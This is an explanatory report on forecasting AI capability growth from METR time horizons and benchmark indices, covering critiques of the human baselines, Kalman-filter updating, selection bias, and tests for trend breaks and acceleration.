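METR's time horizon is another capability scale, but it bases each task's difficulty on how long people take to do it. METR pays people with relevant skills to do each task and averages the times of those who succeed. The previous section gave the curve that METR fits to each AI model's results. It is the item-response equation, with the logarithm of the time horizon as the ability and the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. METR gives each AI model its own slope, whereas Ho and colleagues give one to each benchmark.

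People who have never seen a benchmark can understand the unit, and the scale covers a wide range. METR's original suite combined 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds, 97 software tasks that mostly take between a minute and five hours, and seven AI research tasks of at least eight hours. As Lee recounts, METR could place GPT-3.5 at about 30 seconds and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours on the same chart. The scale still has an upper limit, because someone has to supply the long tasks. In January METR increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but soon afterwards its interval for Opus 4.6 still ran from 5 to 66 hours.

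The 50% point is where the fitted curve gives a model an even chance of success, and METR reads an 80% point off the same curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports both figures for Opus 4.5 on the old suite: 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, the highest on record at the time, and 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. A planner could therefore have reported a large gain or almost none from the same test runs. The ratio between the two points depends on β, the steepness of the curve. When β is 1, the 80% time horizon is a quarter of the 50% one. Opus 4.5's was about an eleventh, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.58.

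Many uses require much higher reliability than 80%. The curve puts the 99% time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about seven seconds, but that number is nearly useless because it depends on the exact shape of the curve where METR has little data. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or wrongly scored. If flaws in the tasks capped every AI model's success rate at 98%, the estimated 99% time horizon of every model would be zero.

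The same note warns against speculating about time horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration, and different reasonable ways of adding longer tasks could produce quite different trends. This objection applies to the planner's 2,000-hour milestone. Until she defines what a 2,000-hour task consists of, no one could observe whether the milestone has been reached.

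### How good are the human times?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His main criticism is of the human baselines. METR recruited its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks, and its original analysis used 286 successful attempts on the 97 software tasks, or about three per task. Witkin objects that nobody can generalize from three acquaintances of METR's staff to software engineers at large, and that METR paid the testers by the hour, so they earned more by working slowly.

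Bonuses made the pay scheme less lopsided than that suggests. By Witkin's own account, a tester who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time on the task, and the fastest tester received a further full hourly rate multiplied by that average. At a rate of $75 and an average of four hours, the fastest tester, finishing in three hours, would earn $675 including hourly pay, while a slow one who succeeded after six hours would earn $600. The bonuses therefore reward speed only for testers with a chance of finishing first, and a tester who doesn't expect to do so still earns more by taking longer.

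Small samples and biased times affect the level of a time horizon much more than its growth. If every human time is double what it should be, every time horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people changed the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The source is an unreviewed blog post and AI wrote nearly all of the code, but the code is public and the result fits the arithmetic above.

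Some of the errors make AI look worse than it is. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, and when ErnestScribbler took these attempts into account, the time horizons rose by between 28% and 47%. An error that grows with task length would distort the doubling time, and could arise if stronger engineers did the harder tasks. If they finished long tasks in half the time a typical engineer needs, a measured rise from 30 minutes to 8 hours (four doublings) would really be a rise to 16 hours (five doublings), and progress would be faster than METR's figures show. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

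Even a perfect average time would depend on who was timed. METR times people who have the general skills but don't know the particular project, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. A company that wants to know which of its staff's tasks an AI model could take over should therefore time its own staff.

Witkin also suspects that AI models have seen some of the answers. He matched 35 of the 46 task families in the original suite to a published list of contamination risks. Eleven had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks. The effect may be modest. When METR left out the public tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by less than one doubling, or about three months of progress at the 131-day pace. Memorized answers may not have caused the drop, since the public tasks may simply suit the model better.

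### Inferring human times from AI results

Human baselines also limit the length of tasks METR's method can cover, because timing one person on a 2,000-hour task would take a year of full-time work. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid new human trials by using AI models' performance on a task to estimate how long a person would need for it.

The study uses successes and failures on METR's 170 tasks and on four other benchmarks, which cover bug fixing, machine-learning competitions, professional office work and cybersecurity. Results were available for about half of the possible pairs of AI model and task. The study estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from these results with the item-response equation. On METR's tasks, where the human times are known, it fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The line accounts for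 81% of the variation, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the human time by about 2.26. A task three units harder than a one-hour task should therefore take a person about eleven and a half hours, even if nobody has timed it.

Putting AI models on the same line gives their time horizons, which doubled about every six months. Liu and colleagues present this as independent validation of METR's exponential trend. This doubling time is close to the seven months in METR's original paper but longer than the 131 days in METR's January release, which covered only the period since 2023.

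The validation is only partly independent, because METR's human times calibrate the line. If those times are all double what they should be, the new estimates will be too. The method also assumes that difficulty and human time are related in the same way on other benchmarks as on METR's. A short, tricky puzzle can be too hard for most AI models, while a long, routine job may be easy for them, so the method would estimate the wrong human time for both. Even on METR's tasks, the relationship may not be linear. In the flat range that Fithian found, from 2 to 30 minutes, a task's difficulty is little help in estimating whether a person would need five minutes or twenty-five.

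Liu and colleagues' method saves the most effort on tasks of medium difficulty, which some AI models solve and others fail. They left out the cybersecurity tasks that no AI model had solved, because difficulty estimates for those tasks would have been unreliable. The method therefore can't replace human trials for the very long tasks that would extend METR's scale.

### Tasks that require judgement

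Witkin's other main objection, which better timing would not resolve, is that METR's tasks are too tidy. METR listed ways they differ from real work: a program can score the result, no other people or AI agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, a single mistake rarely ruins the attempt, and the surroundings stay the same unless the AI changes them. METR also rated its tasks for messiness, and on the messiest half, no AI model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its main result. The result is strong evidence against reading a time horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. It is weaker evidence about the pace of progress, because AI models can improve quickly from a low level, and the study, published in March 2025, predates every model the planner uses.

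In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included open-ended tasks that bear on whether AI can automate AI research. According to Newsroom America, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but AI models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. The models failed to design useful evaluations and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the weak results.

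In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for correct solutions. This works well in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to do when success is unclear or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. Most benchmarks also consist of tasks that a computer can check, so the Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's original time horizon both lean toward the work that developers can train for most easily. Their close agreement is good evidence that AI models are improving at that kind of work, but it can't show that the models' judgement is improving as fast.

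Fithian recommends reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that show how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI, especially as test suites gain longer tasks. Kinniment and colleagues include an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. The planner should check these before adding the new figures to her series, and she should keep the results on judgement tasks as a separate series. If she averaged the two series into one score, a rapid gain in coding could hide a lack of progress in choosing what to work on, and some of the milestones she wants to date depend on both.

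## Fitting the trend and updating it with each new model

Once the planner has put her time horizons on one scale, she can estimate how capable the leading AI models are and how fast they are improving. She also needs a rule for revising both estimates when a new AI model beats or misses her forecast. A state-space model calculates the revision using two judgements she made in January, about how noisy a single measurement is and how readily the growth rate changes.

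### What a straight line assumes

METR's original study of time horizons, by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log₂ h = a + t/D + ε

Here h is a model's time horizon, t is its release date, D is the doubling time and ε is the error. With base-2 logarithms, one unit is one doubling, so an error of 0.5 means a measurement is off by a factor of about 1.4. For leading models released between 2019 and early 2025, the doubling time was 207 days (95% interval 166 to 240). An exponential fitted these data much better than a linear or a hyperbolic trend, according to METR's tracker. METR also advises against fitting an S-shaped curve, because it has seen no slowdown and because, when all the data lie on the early rise of such a curve, small changes in them lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

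The straight line assumes a constant growth rate. If the rate changes, the only sign in the fit is a run of points on the same side of the line. An analyst can leave out the older models, but the estimated doubling time then depends on which model she starts from.

She also assumes that the errors are independent, so that a high reading for one model doesn't make a high reading for the next more likely. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting method, gives every point equal weight, regardless of its age or precision. Equal weighting did little harm in the original study, where other weightings hardly changed the slope. By 2026 the precision of the readings varied much more. The upper end of METR's interval was about four times the lower end for GPT-5, and 13 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

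### Level, growth rate and gain

A state-space model lets the level and the growth rate change over time. It has three equations, in which a prime marks the value at the new model's release:

Level: L′ = L + Δ·g + w

Growth rate: g′ = g + v

Observation: y = L′ + e

L is the logarithm of the leading model's true time horizon, which nobody observes. The growth rate g is in doublings per day, Δ is the number of days since the previous model, y is the logarithm of the measured time horizon, and e is measurement noise. The terms w and v are process noise, or real departures from the trend, such as an unusually good training run (w) or a lasting change in the growth rate (v). If the planner sets both to zero, she gets a straight-line fit again, but with more weight on precise measurements than on imprecise ones.

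The standard way to update such a model is the Kalman filter. It gives the exact Bayesian answer when the equations are linear and the noise follows a normal distribution, as *SpecKCast* (2026) explains in applying it to faster image generation. The filter first forecasts the new level and the variance of that forecast, P, which is the variance of the old estimate plus that of the process noise. It then compares P with R, the variance of the measurement noise:

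K = P / (P + R)

updated level = forecast + K × (y − forecast)

K is the gain, the share of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. It is near 1 when the measurement is very precise (R is small), so the estimate moves almost all the way to the measured value, and near 0 when the measurement is very noisy, so the estimate hardly moves. Risk modellers can smooth economic forecasts with the same steps before estimating loan defaults, as in *Stabilising Lifetime PD Models under Forecast Uncertainty* (2025).

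### A worked update

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and 109 days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The following example uses the figures METR published in January 2026, before the March correction, so it does not give a current estimate.

GPT-5 had a time horizon of 214 minutes, with a 95% interval from 117 to 480. That interval is 2.04 doublings wide. A 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so the standard deviation is 0.52 doublings and the variance 0.270. For simplicity, the planner starts from this one reading, ignores older models, and treats the growth rate as known.

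At 131 days per doubling, 109 days is 0.83 doublings, so the estimate grows from 214 minutes to 214 × 2^0.83, or about 381 minutes. She sets the process noise for this period at 0.3 doublings, which adds 0.3² = 0.090 to the variance P and brings it to 0.360.

The measurement for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The same calculation gives a standard deviation of 0.54 doublings, so R is 0.287. The gain is 0.360 / (0.360 + 0.287), or about 0.56.

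Opus 4.5's result of 320 minutes beat GPT-5 but was below the forecast of 381, so the surprise is log₂(320/381) = −0.252 doublings. Multiplying by the gain K gives −0.140, which lowers the estimate to 381 × 2^−0.140, or about 346 minutes. The new variance is (1 − K) × P = 0.160, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 200 to 600 minutes.

She made up the process noise, so she should see how much it matters.

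| Assumption | Gain | Updated level |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.56 | 346 minutes |
| Process noise halved, to 0.15 doublings | 0.50 | 349 minutes |
| Process noise doubled, to 0.6 doublings | 0.69 | 338 minutes |
| Measurement noise for Opus 4.5 halved | 0.83 | 329 minutes |
| Measurement noise for Opus 4.5 doubled | 0.24 | 365 minutes |

Halving or doubling the process noise moves the answer by no more than eight minutes, because the surprise was only a quarter of a doubling. The two noise settings matter more when a result is far from the forecast. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, when the updated trend gave about 8.5 hours, and it measured 12. But the interval that Lee quotes, from 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of 0.95 doublings. The gain is then only about 0.2, and the estimate rises to about nine hours. Had METR measured Opus 4.6 as precisely as Opus 4.5, it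 would have risen to almost ten. (This second step mixes January figures with a corrected one, which a real tool shouldn't do.)

The Opus 4.5 result changes the estimated growth rate even less than the level. METR's interval for the doubling time ran from 107 to 161 days. If the planner starts with that uncertainty and adds no process noise to the growth rate, her doubling time lengthens by about half a day. Only a run of surprises in the same direction would change it much. The example is slightly circular, because METR had already included Opus 4.5 in the fit that gave 131 days. A live tool would use the growth rate estimated before the new model came out.

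Old readings gradually lose their influence. With the same noise levels and similar gaps between models, the gain settles at about 0.42 after several updates, and the four latest readings make up almost 90% of the weight in the estimated level. The planner doesn't need a cut-off date for old data, though her choice of process noise affects how quickly old readings lose influence.

She can check that choice because the filter predicts a range for each measurement before it arrives. For Opus 4.5, the 95% range was about 130 to 1,140 minutes. If far more than one reading in twenty falls outside these ranges, her noise settings are too small. But METR's January release had only 11 record-setting models, too few to distinguish a process noise of 0.2 from one of 0.4, so she should run the forecast with several values and show the spread of results.

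Small changes to the equations can affect a forecast more than the noise does. *SpecKCast* multiplies the growth rate by a damping factor at each step, which is sensible for a short process that settles down. If the planner copied this and let the growth rate shrink by 10% every 109 days, all future growth would add up to about 8.3 doublings. The forecast time horizon would level off near 1,840 hours and never reach her 2,000-hour milestone, although the next few forecasts would look almost normal.

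### Errors that all the models share

The filter treats measurement errors as independent, but METR gives its models the same tasks. Tasks that take people equally long vary widely in difficulty for AI, so if METR happens to pick ones that are easy for AI, every model's time horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues found that models tend to complete the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between models. The researchers are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend, where such errors largely cancel, than in any single time horizon.

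Measuring more models on the same tasks doesn't reduce the shared error. Suppose ten models have the same true ability, and each reading has a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, with half of the variance shared. The average of the ten readings would have a standard deviation of 0.37 doublings, but a calculation that assumed independent errors would give 0.16.

In the worked update, assuming that the models share half of the error variance widens the interval from about 200–600 minutes to about 180–655. The gain rises slightly, to 0.6, because part of the error is the same for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 and cancels when the planner compares them. METR also says that its error bars are somewhat smaller for comparisons between models than for levels. The planner can add the shared error to the filter as another hidden quantity, which stays fixed until METR changes its task suite. If she has the results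 for each task, she can instead draw a random sample of tasks, refit every model and the trend on that sample, and repeat thousands of times.

Some shared errors do not cancel in the slope. METR's January suite had 31 tasks that take humans eight hours or more. METR had human times for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Errors in those estimates mostly affect the results for the strongest models. METR's Tom Cunningham has pointed out that a consistent bias in the estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025.

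Even random errors in task length can have this effect. The tasks with the longest estimated times are likely to include many whose times METR overestimated, which inflates the time horizons of models near the top of the range. METR tried to correct for this and found that the 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 might fall by 25% to 40%, or 0.4 to 0.7 doublings, while the horizons of models before Opus 4.5 hardly changed. METR is very unsure of these figures. Its published intervals omit this error, so the planner should use a larger R for the newest models than those intervals imply.

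### Developers and flexible curves

A single frontier trend can't be used to answer questions about one company, such as how far behind a rival is. Fitting a separate trend for each developer would often mean relying on two or three AI models. A hierarchical Bayesian model is a compromise that gives each developer its own growth rate but assumes these rates cluster around a common average. The less data there is on a developer, the closer its estimated rate stays to that average.

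Suppose developers average 2.8 doublings a year, and their true rates vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.5. A trend fitted to one developer's models gives 4 doublings a year, with a standard error of 1.5. The weight on that developer's data has the same form as the Kalman gain, 0.5² / (0.5² + 1.5²) = 0.1, so the estimate of its rate is about 2.9. If the developer had released enough models to bring the standard error down to 0.5, the weight would be 0.5 and the estimate 3.4.

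This method helps little if a planner only wants to estimate when the first model will reach a milestone. Ho and colleagues found that the top ten models, from several developers, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their capability scale. At 0.55 units a year, that is a little over four months of progress, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error. The method is more useful for scenarios about the gap between companies, or between open-weight and closed models.

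Gaussian processes fit a curve without requiring the analyst to choose its formula. The analyst specifies an average curve and how strongly values at nearby dates resemble each other, and the method returns a smooth estimate with an uncertainty interval at every date. *Time Series Analysis in Machine Learning* (2026) gives examples from astronomy, such as modeling a star's irregular activity or the changing brightness of quasars. Gaussian processes suit a planner who wants to estimate past values, such as the level of frontier capability in a month when nobody tested a model.

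Gaussian processes are riskier for forecasting. In the most common version, a data point's influence fades with distance in time, and the forecast drifts back to the average curve. If that curve is flat, the latest model is four doublings above it, and influence fades over about a year, the forecast for two years ahead would be only roughly half a doubling above the curve. The method would therefore predict that AI gets much worse. If the average curve is a straight line, the distant forecast is that same line. The state-space model in this section is a special kind of Gaussian process that continues at the latest growth rate with a widening interval.

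### Compute and capability factors as predictors

To ask what would happen if companies bought fewer chips, the planner needs a regression on training compute. Ho and colleagues relate a model's ability C to its training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

The number k measures how much ability increases with more compute, and b rises as training methods improve. Because models in the same family share training methods, k was estimated within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where it averaged 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by about 0.3 units a year among leading models. Better training methods alone would therefore account for a little over half of the total gain of 0.55 units a year.

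If training compute stopped growing and methods kept improving at the same rate, ability would rise by 0.3 units a year. By Ho and colleagues' formula for converting ability to time horizons, the doubling time would go from about four months to seven and a half. But their estimate of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, because k differed a lot between the three families, so the doubling time could be anywhere from four and a half months to almost two years. Companies might also discover fewer new methods if they had less compute for experiments. The planner can therefore get only a rough answer to her question about chips from the regression.

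Another approach, which Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced in 2024 as observational scaling laws, predicts a benchmark score from a few underlying capabilities. It uses the published scores of existing models, whereas ordinary scaling laws require a developer to train a series of models of different sizes. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes the method as reducing each model's scores to a few capability factors and relating those to scores on a new benchmark through an S-shaped curve. Within a model family, the factors depend on scale. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve only to weaker models and predicted the scores of stronger ones more accurately than laws based on compute or parameter count.

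Ho and colleagues' single scale resembles a one-factor version. They compared how well it and individual benchmarks predicted METR's time horizons. Their scale accounted for 85% of the variation, against 75% for GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath accounted for 97%, but with data on only about ten models, that result may be due to chance.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested forecasting methods on past results from six benchmarks, then applied the one they judged best to three harder tests of AI agents, including SWE-bench Verified. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample of about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of a model) to estimate the score that only a small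 share of models exceed at each level of training compute. The boundary fitted to older models also fit later ones well on four of six benchmarks, where the share of models below it was within two percentage points of the target. On mathematics, the boundary for a given amount of compute kept rising each year.

These regressions suit questions about a known compute budget, such as what a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could build. Few compute figures are public for the leading closed models, so a trend over release dates remains the practical choice for them.

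### What flexible machine learning adds

Flexible machine learning adds almost nothing to a forecast of the frontier trend itself, because there is too little data. Even if the planner links several versions of METR's tests, she has at most a few dozen dated points. A neural network with one input and a single layer of ten units has 31 parameters, nearly three times the number of record-setting models in METR's January release. It could fit every point and still extrapolate in almost any direction beyond them. Boosted trees, another popular method, normally predict by combining averages of past values, so they forecast no further AI progress after the last date in the data.

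The January release has results for 14 models on 228 tasks, about 3,200 combinations, most with several runs. This is enough data to estimate how difficulty depends on a task's subject as well as its length, or to predict how a model would do on a task it hasn't been tested on. The runs can also make each point on the trend more precise, but they provide little evidence about how the trend moves between points because the models have only 14 release dates.

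Simple statistical models do well even with this richer data. METR compared about a dozen ways of relating success to task length. For each AI model, it removed one family of similar tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model predicted best. METR had first tried pulling each AI model's steepness toward the average, as a hierarchical model would. Predictions improved as the pull got stronger, so METR settled on one shared value.

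A flexible smoother called LOESS did about as well as most of the logistic curves. But when METR added noise to the task lengths to test its methods, the LOESS curve for Opus 4.6 sometimes never crossed 50%, so it gave no time horizon. For Opus 4.6, reasonable curves gave 50% time horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5.

Forecasters can also combine flexible models with Kalman filters. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) describes how electricity forecasters, who get new readings all the time, fit a model made of smooth curves to years of demand data, then use a Kalman filter to adjust its output to recent demand. An AI forecaster could similarly use a flexible method to estimate each model's ability from thousands of task results, then pass the estimate and its error to a simple filter that tracks the trend.

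### Which models enter the trend

Forecasters usually fit the trend to the frontier, meaning the best models available, but they define it differently. Ho and colleagues count models that set a record when they came out. Liu and colleagues take the best model in each two-month window. Pimpale and colleagues define the frontier separately for each predictor. When the predictor is compute, a model is on the frontier if no model trained with less compute scored higher, so a small, efficient model can qualify without setting a record.

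Selecting only record-setting models also favors measurements that happen to be too high. Suppose several models are equally able and their measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The highest of two measurements will be too high by 0.28 doublings on average, and the highest of four by 0.51. If the number of close competitors grows from two to four over a year, the record will rise by an extra 0.23 doublings on average, even if no model is more capable. A true doubling time of 131 days would then appear to be about 121 days.

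The planner can reduce this bias by fitting the trend to all the models from leading developers and estimating how far each one is from the frontier. Zhang and colleagues' boundary would also help, because a high percentile depends less on one lucky score than a maximum does. But the boundary requires many models, and METR measures few.

METR's tracker also doesn't include all of the most capable models, as METR itself says. At one point it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as missing. METR publishes a result only when it is confident in its estimate. The strongest models are the hardest to measure with existing tasks, so results are most likely to be missing where progress has been fastest.

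Other results arrive late. METR took about two weeks to add Opus 4.6, but it didn't add GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, until 4 February 2026. The tool should insert a late result at the model's release date and rerun the filter from there. Until the result arrives, the estimate should become less certain. With the noise levels from the worked update, six months without a reading widen the planner's 95% interval from about 0.8 doublings on either side to 1.1. If METR can only establish that a model's time horizon is above 16 hours, the planner should enter 16 hours as a lower bound, because entering it as an exact value could wrongly pull the trend down.

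Trends based on release dates can also miss progress, since developers have working models before the public does. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, with ten business days of access. It asked, among other things, whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development. A trend fitted to public releases would not show any such effect until later. If companies have their best models three months before release, those models are about 0.7 doublings ahead of the best public ones, which makes their time horizon about 1.6 times as long.

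A constant delay before release shifts the trend's level but not its growth rate, while a growing delay distorts both. Suppose companies develop models at a steady pace but lengthen their safety testing, so that the delay rises from one month to four over a year of development. Twelve months of progress then reach the public over fifteen months. The measured doubling time rises from 131 days to about 164, and a chart of public releases would show AI progress slowing even though development had not slowed.

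## Telling a change in the trend from noise

The Kalman filter revises its estimate of the growth rate a little with each new model, which works well when progress speeds up or slows down gradually. If the growth rate suddenly doubled, the filter would take many models to catch up. The planner therefore needs a separate test for a trend break, a lasting change in the rate of progress. A test sensitive enough to detect a real break without months of delay will sometimes mistake a lucky measurement for one.

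### How the starting year changes the forecast

METR's January 2026 table gives three doubling times, depending on the first year included. A planner might start from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 with a time horizon of 320 minutes, and ask when a model will reach 167 hours, which METR's staff count as a working month.

| Data used | Doubling time | 167 hours reached | Forecast for end of March 2026 |
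|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | 8 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | 10 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | 14 hours |

The three dates span almost 18 months, although they all use the same test and starting point. The March correction matters much less, since lowering the Opus 4.5 figure by the full 20% would make each date one to two months later. These dates illustrate how sensitive the method is and shouldn't be used as forecasts. METR's Megan Kinniment told IEEE Spectrum that such dates only extrapolate the trend on METR's own tasks.

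The latest model on METR's tracker in August was Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March and estimated to have a time horizon of 16 hours or more. That is closest to the fastest trend, but it is only about 0.6 doublings above the middle one, little more than the typical error of a single measurement. METR's tasks also stop giving reliable results at 16 hours. By November METR had longer tasks, but Kinniment and colleagues still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in the title of their update.

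An analyst who starts her trend in 2024 assumes that something changed around then. If she tried several starting years and kept the one with the most striking result, she might find a change in pure noise. She needs a method that accounts for that search. METR's table gives no confidence interval for the 88.6-day doubling time, and the old tasks gave 108.9 days for the same period.

### A regression with an unknown break date

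The simplest method adds a bend to the straight line:

y = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ) + ε

Here y is the logarithm of the time horizon, t is the release date, τ is the date of the break and c is the change in the growth rate. The analyst fits the line for every plausible τ, keeps the date with the smallest squared error, and then checks whether the bend improves the fit enough to justify two extra parameters, c and τ. A common test is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for each parameter. With the 11 record-setting models in METR's January release, a bend passes only if it reduces the squared error by at least 35%. With 30 models, a 20% reduction is enough.

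Testing many possible break dates makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 40%. Neighbouring break dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but it is still well above 5%. A common remedy is to require a change of about three standard errors instead of two.

The next table shows how much delay this causes, by giving the point at which the average result would cross the threshold. It assumes one leading model every three months, a measurement error of 0.5 doublings and a doubling time of 131 days before the break.

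| What happens | Alarm at 2 standard errors | Alarm at 3 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time falls to 65 days | 2nd model, 6 months | 2nd model, 6 months |
| Doubling time falls to 100 days | 4th model, 12 months | 5th model, 15 months |
| No break | False alarm in up to 9% of years | False alarm in up to 0.5% of years |

The stricter threshold adds almost no delay in detecting a large break. A moderate break takes a year or more to detect with either threshold, and even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats the old trend and the break date as known exactly. A planner who hears that there is "no evidence of acceleration" should ask how large an acceleration the test could have detected by now.

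### Updating the probability of a break

Adams and MacKay's *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) produces a probability instead of an alarm. The method keeps track of the run length, the number of observations since the last break, and gives each possible run length a probability. When a new result arrives, the software makes these calculations:

1. For each run length, it predicts the result using only the data since that break.
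2. It raises the probability of the run lengths that predicted well and lowers the others.
3. It lets each run either continue or end in a new break, with a probability that the analyst has set in advance.
4. It rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

In a simplified example, the trend can break at most once, and only through a doubling of the growth rate. One leading model appears each quarter, again with an error of 0.5 doublings. The first model is 0.7 doublings above the old trend and the second is 1.4 above it, which are the average values after such a break. In the last column, the second model is back on the old trend instead.

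| Assumed chance of a break before each model | After one high result | After two high results | If the second is back on trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 61% | under 1% |
| 5% | 12% | 89% | 2% |
| 20% | 40% | 98% | 10% |

The analyst can trade false alarms against delay by changing the assumed value in the first column. Suppose she reviews her plan whenever the probability of a break exceeds one third. If she assumes 20%, the first model after a quiet period has about a one in nine chance of setting off a false alarm. If she assumes 5%, the chance falls to about one in a hundred, but she will usually have to wait for a second high result before reviewing her plan. AI has had too few clear breaks to estimate this value well, so she should run the calculation with more than one.

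### Averaging over different curves

Besides changing suddenly at a break, progress could accelerate steadily or level off. The planner can fit an exponential, a faster-than-exponential curve and an S-shaped curve, then take a weighted average of their forecasts. A curve's weight rises when it predicts a new result better than the others do.

Suppose she begins with a weight of 60% on the exponential and 20% on each of the others. On the faster curve, the growth rate doubles over the first year. The S-curve levels off at 50 hours. If the new results fall exactly on the faster curve, the weights change like this:

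| | Start | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 60% | 62% | 64% | 40% | 1% |
| Faster than exponential | 20% | 21% | 28% | 60% | 99% |
| S-curve | 20% | 17% | 8% | under 1% | under 1% |

For the first six months the weight on the exponential rises, because the two upper curves are still close together and most of the evidence counts against the S-curve. A false alarm has only a small effect on the weights. If the first result were one doubling above the exponential by luck, the weight on the faster curve would rise only from 20% to 29%. With real data the planner would have to keep re-estimating the curves, so the weights would move more slowly.

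The S-curve's ceiling is the hardest part to estimate. The following curves all begin as the same exponential, with a doubling time of 131 days.

| Ceiling | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 hours | 5.0 hours | 22 | 42 | 49 |
| 500 hours | 5.4 hours | 35 | 170 | 390 |
| None | 5.5 hours | 38 | 260 | 1,800 |

The curve with the lowest ceiling and the curve with no ceiling differ by about 10% today and by a factor of 37 in three years. With an error of 0.5 doublings per measurement, the planner would need around 44 independent measurements at today's level to detect the 10% difference at two standard errors, and METR's January release had 14 models in all. Early data can rule out a ceiling just above the latest model's level, but they can't show whether the real ceiling is 50 hours, 500 hours or far higher. The planner therefore has to base the weight she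 gives an S-curve mainly on her beliefs about limits on chips, data or research.

A forecaster should check whether a flattening curve reflects the limits of the test. If the test has no tasks longer than 30 hours, measurements may level off near that length even while models keep improving.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* places a break in the trend at April 2024. In data up to December 2025, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after that month. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about eight points a year.

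In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported a more thorough test. It covered the index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, the researchers compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, measured how well it predicted later results, then added one observation and repeated the process. Their main criterion was the prediction error over the following six months. They also removed observations to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few of them.

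On the first three measures, the best predictions usually came from fitting two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a one-off jump in ability and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI doesn't claim to know the exact growth rate.

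This result may also explain why the earlier break falls in April 2024, five months before the release of the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. A line that can bend but can't jump has to steepen early to reach the later points. With rates of 8 points a year before the break and 15 after, a jump of only three points in September would move the bend back to April.

The researchers found the same pattern when they filled in the days between releases, which suggests that more frequent releases alone did not create the apparent acceleration. They could not separate the effect of reasoning from that of other changes in the same months, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used while models answer.

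The choice of measures is a stronger reason for caution. The three measures on which progress accelerated consist largely of coding and mathematics, which are easy to train for. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't trained for much. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed an acceleration.

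Later data support the faster rate. In Epoch AI's figures up to 1 September 2026, the index has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. It has not returned to its old pace or clearly accelerated again. This is good evidence of a lasting change in the index's trend. It is less useful for anticipating the next change, because nobody could have fitted a separate trend line for reasoning models before those models existed.

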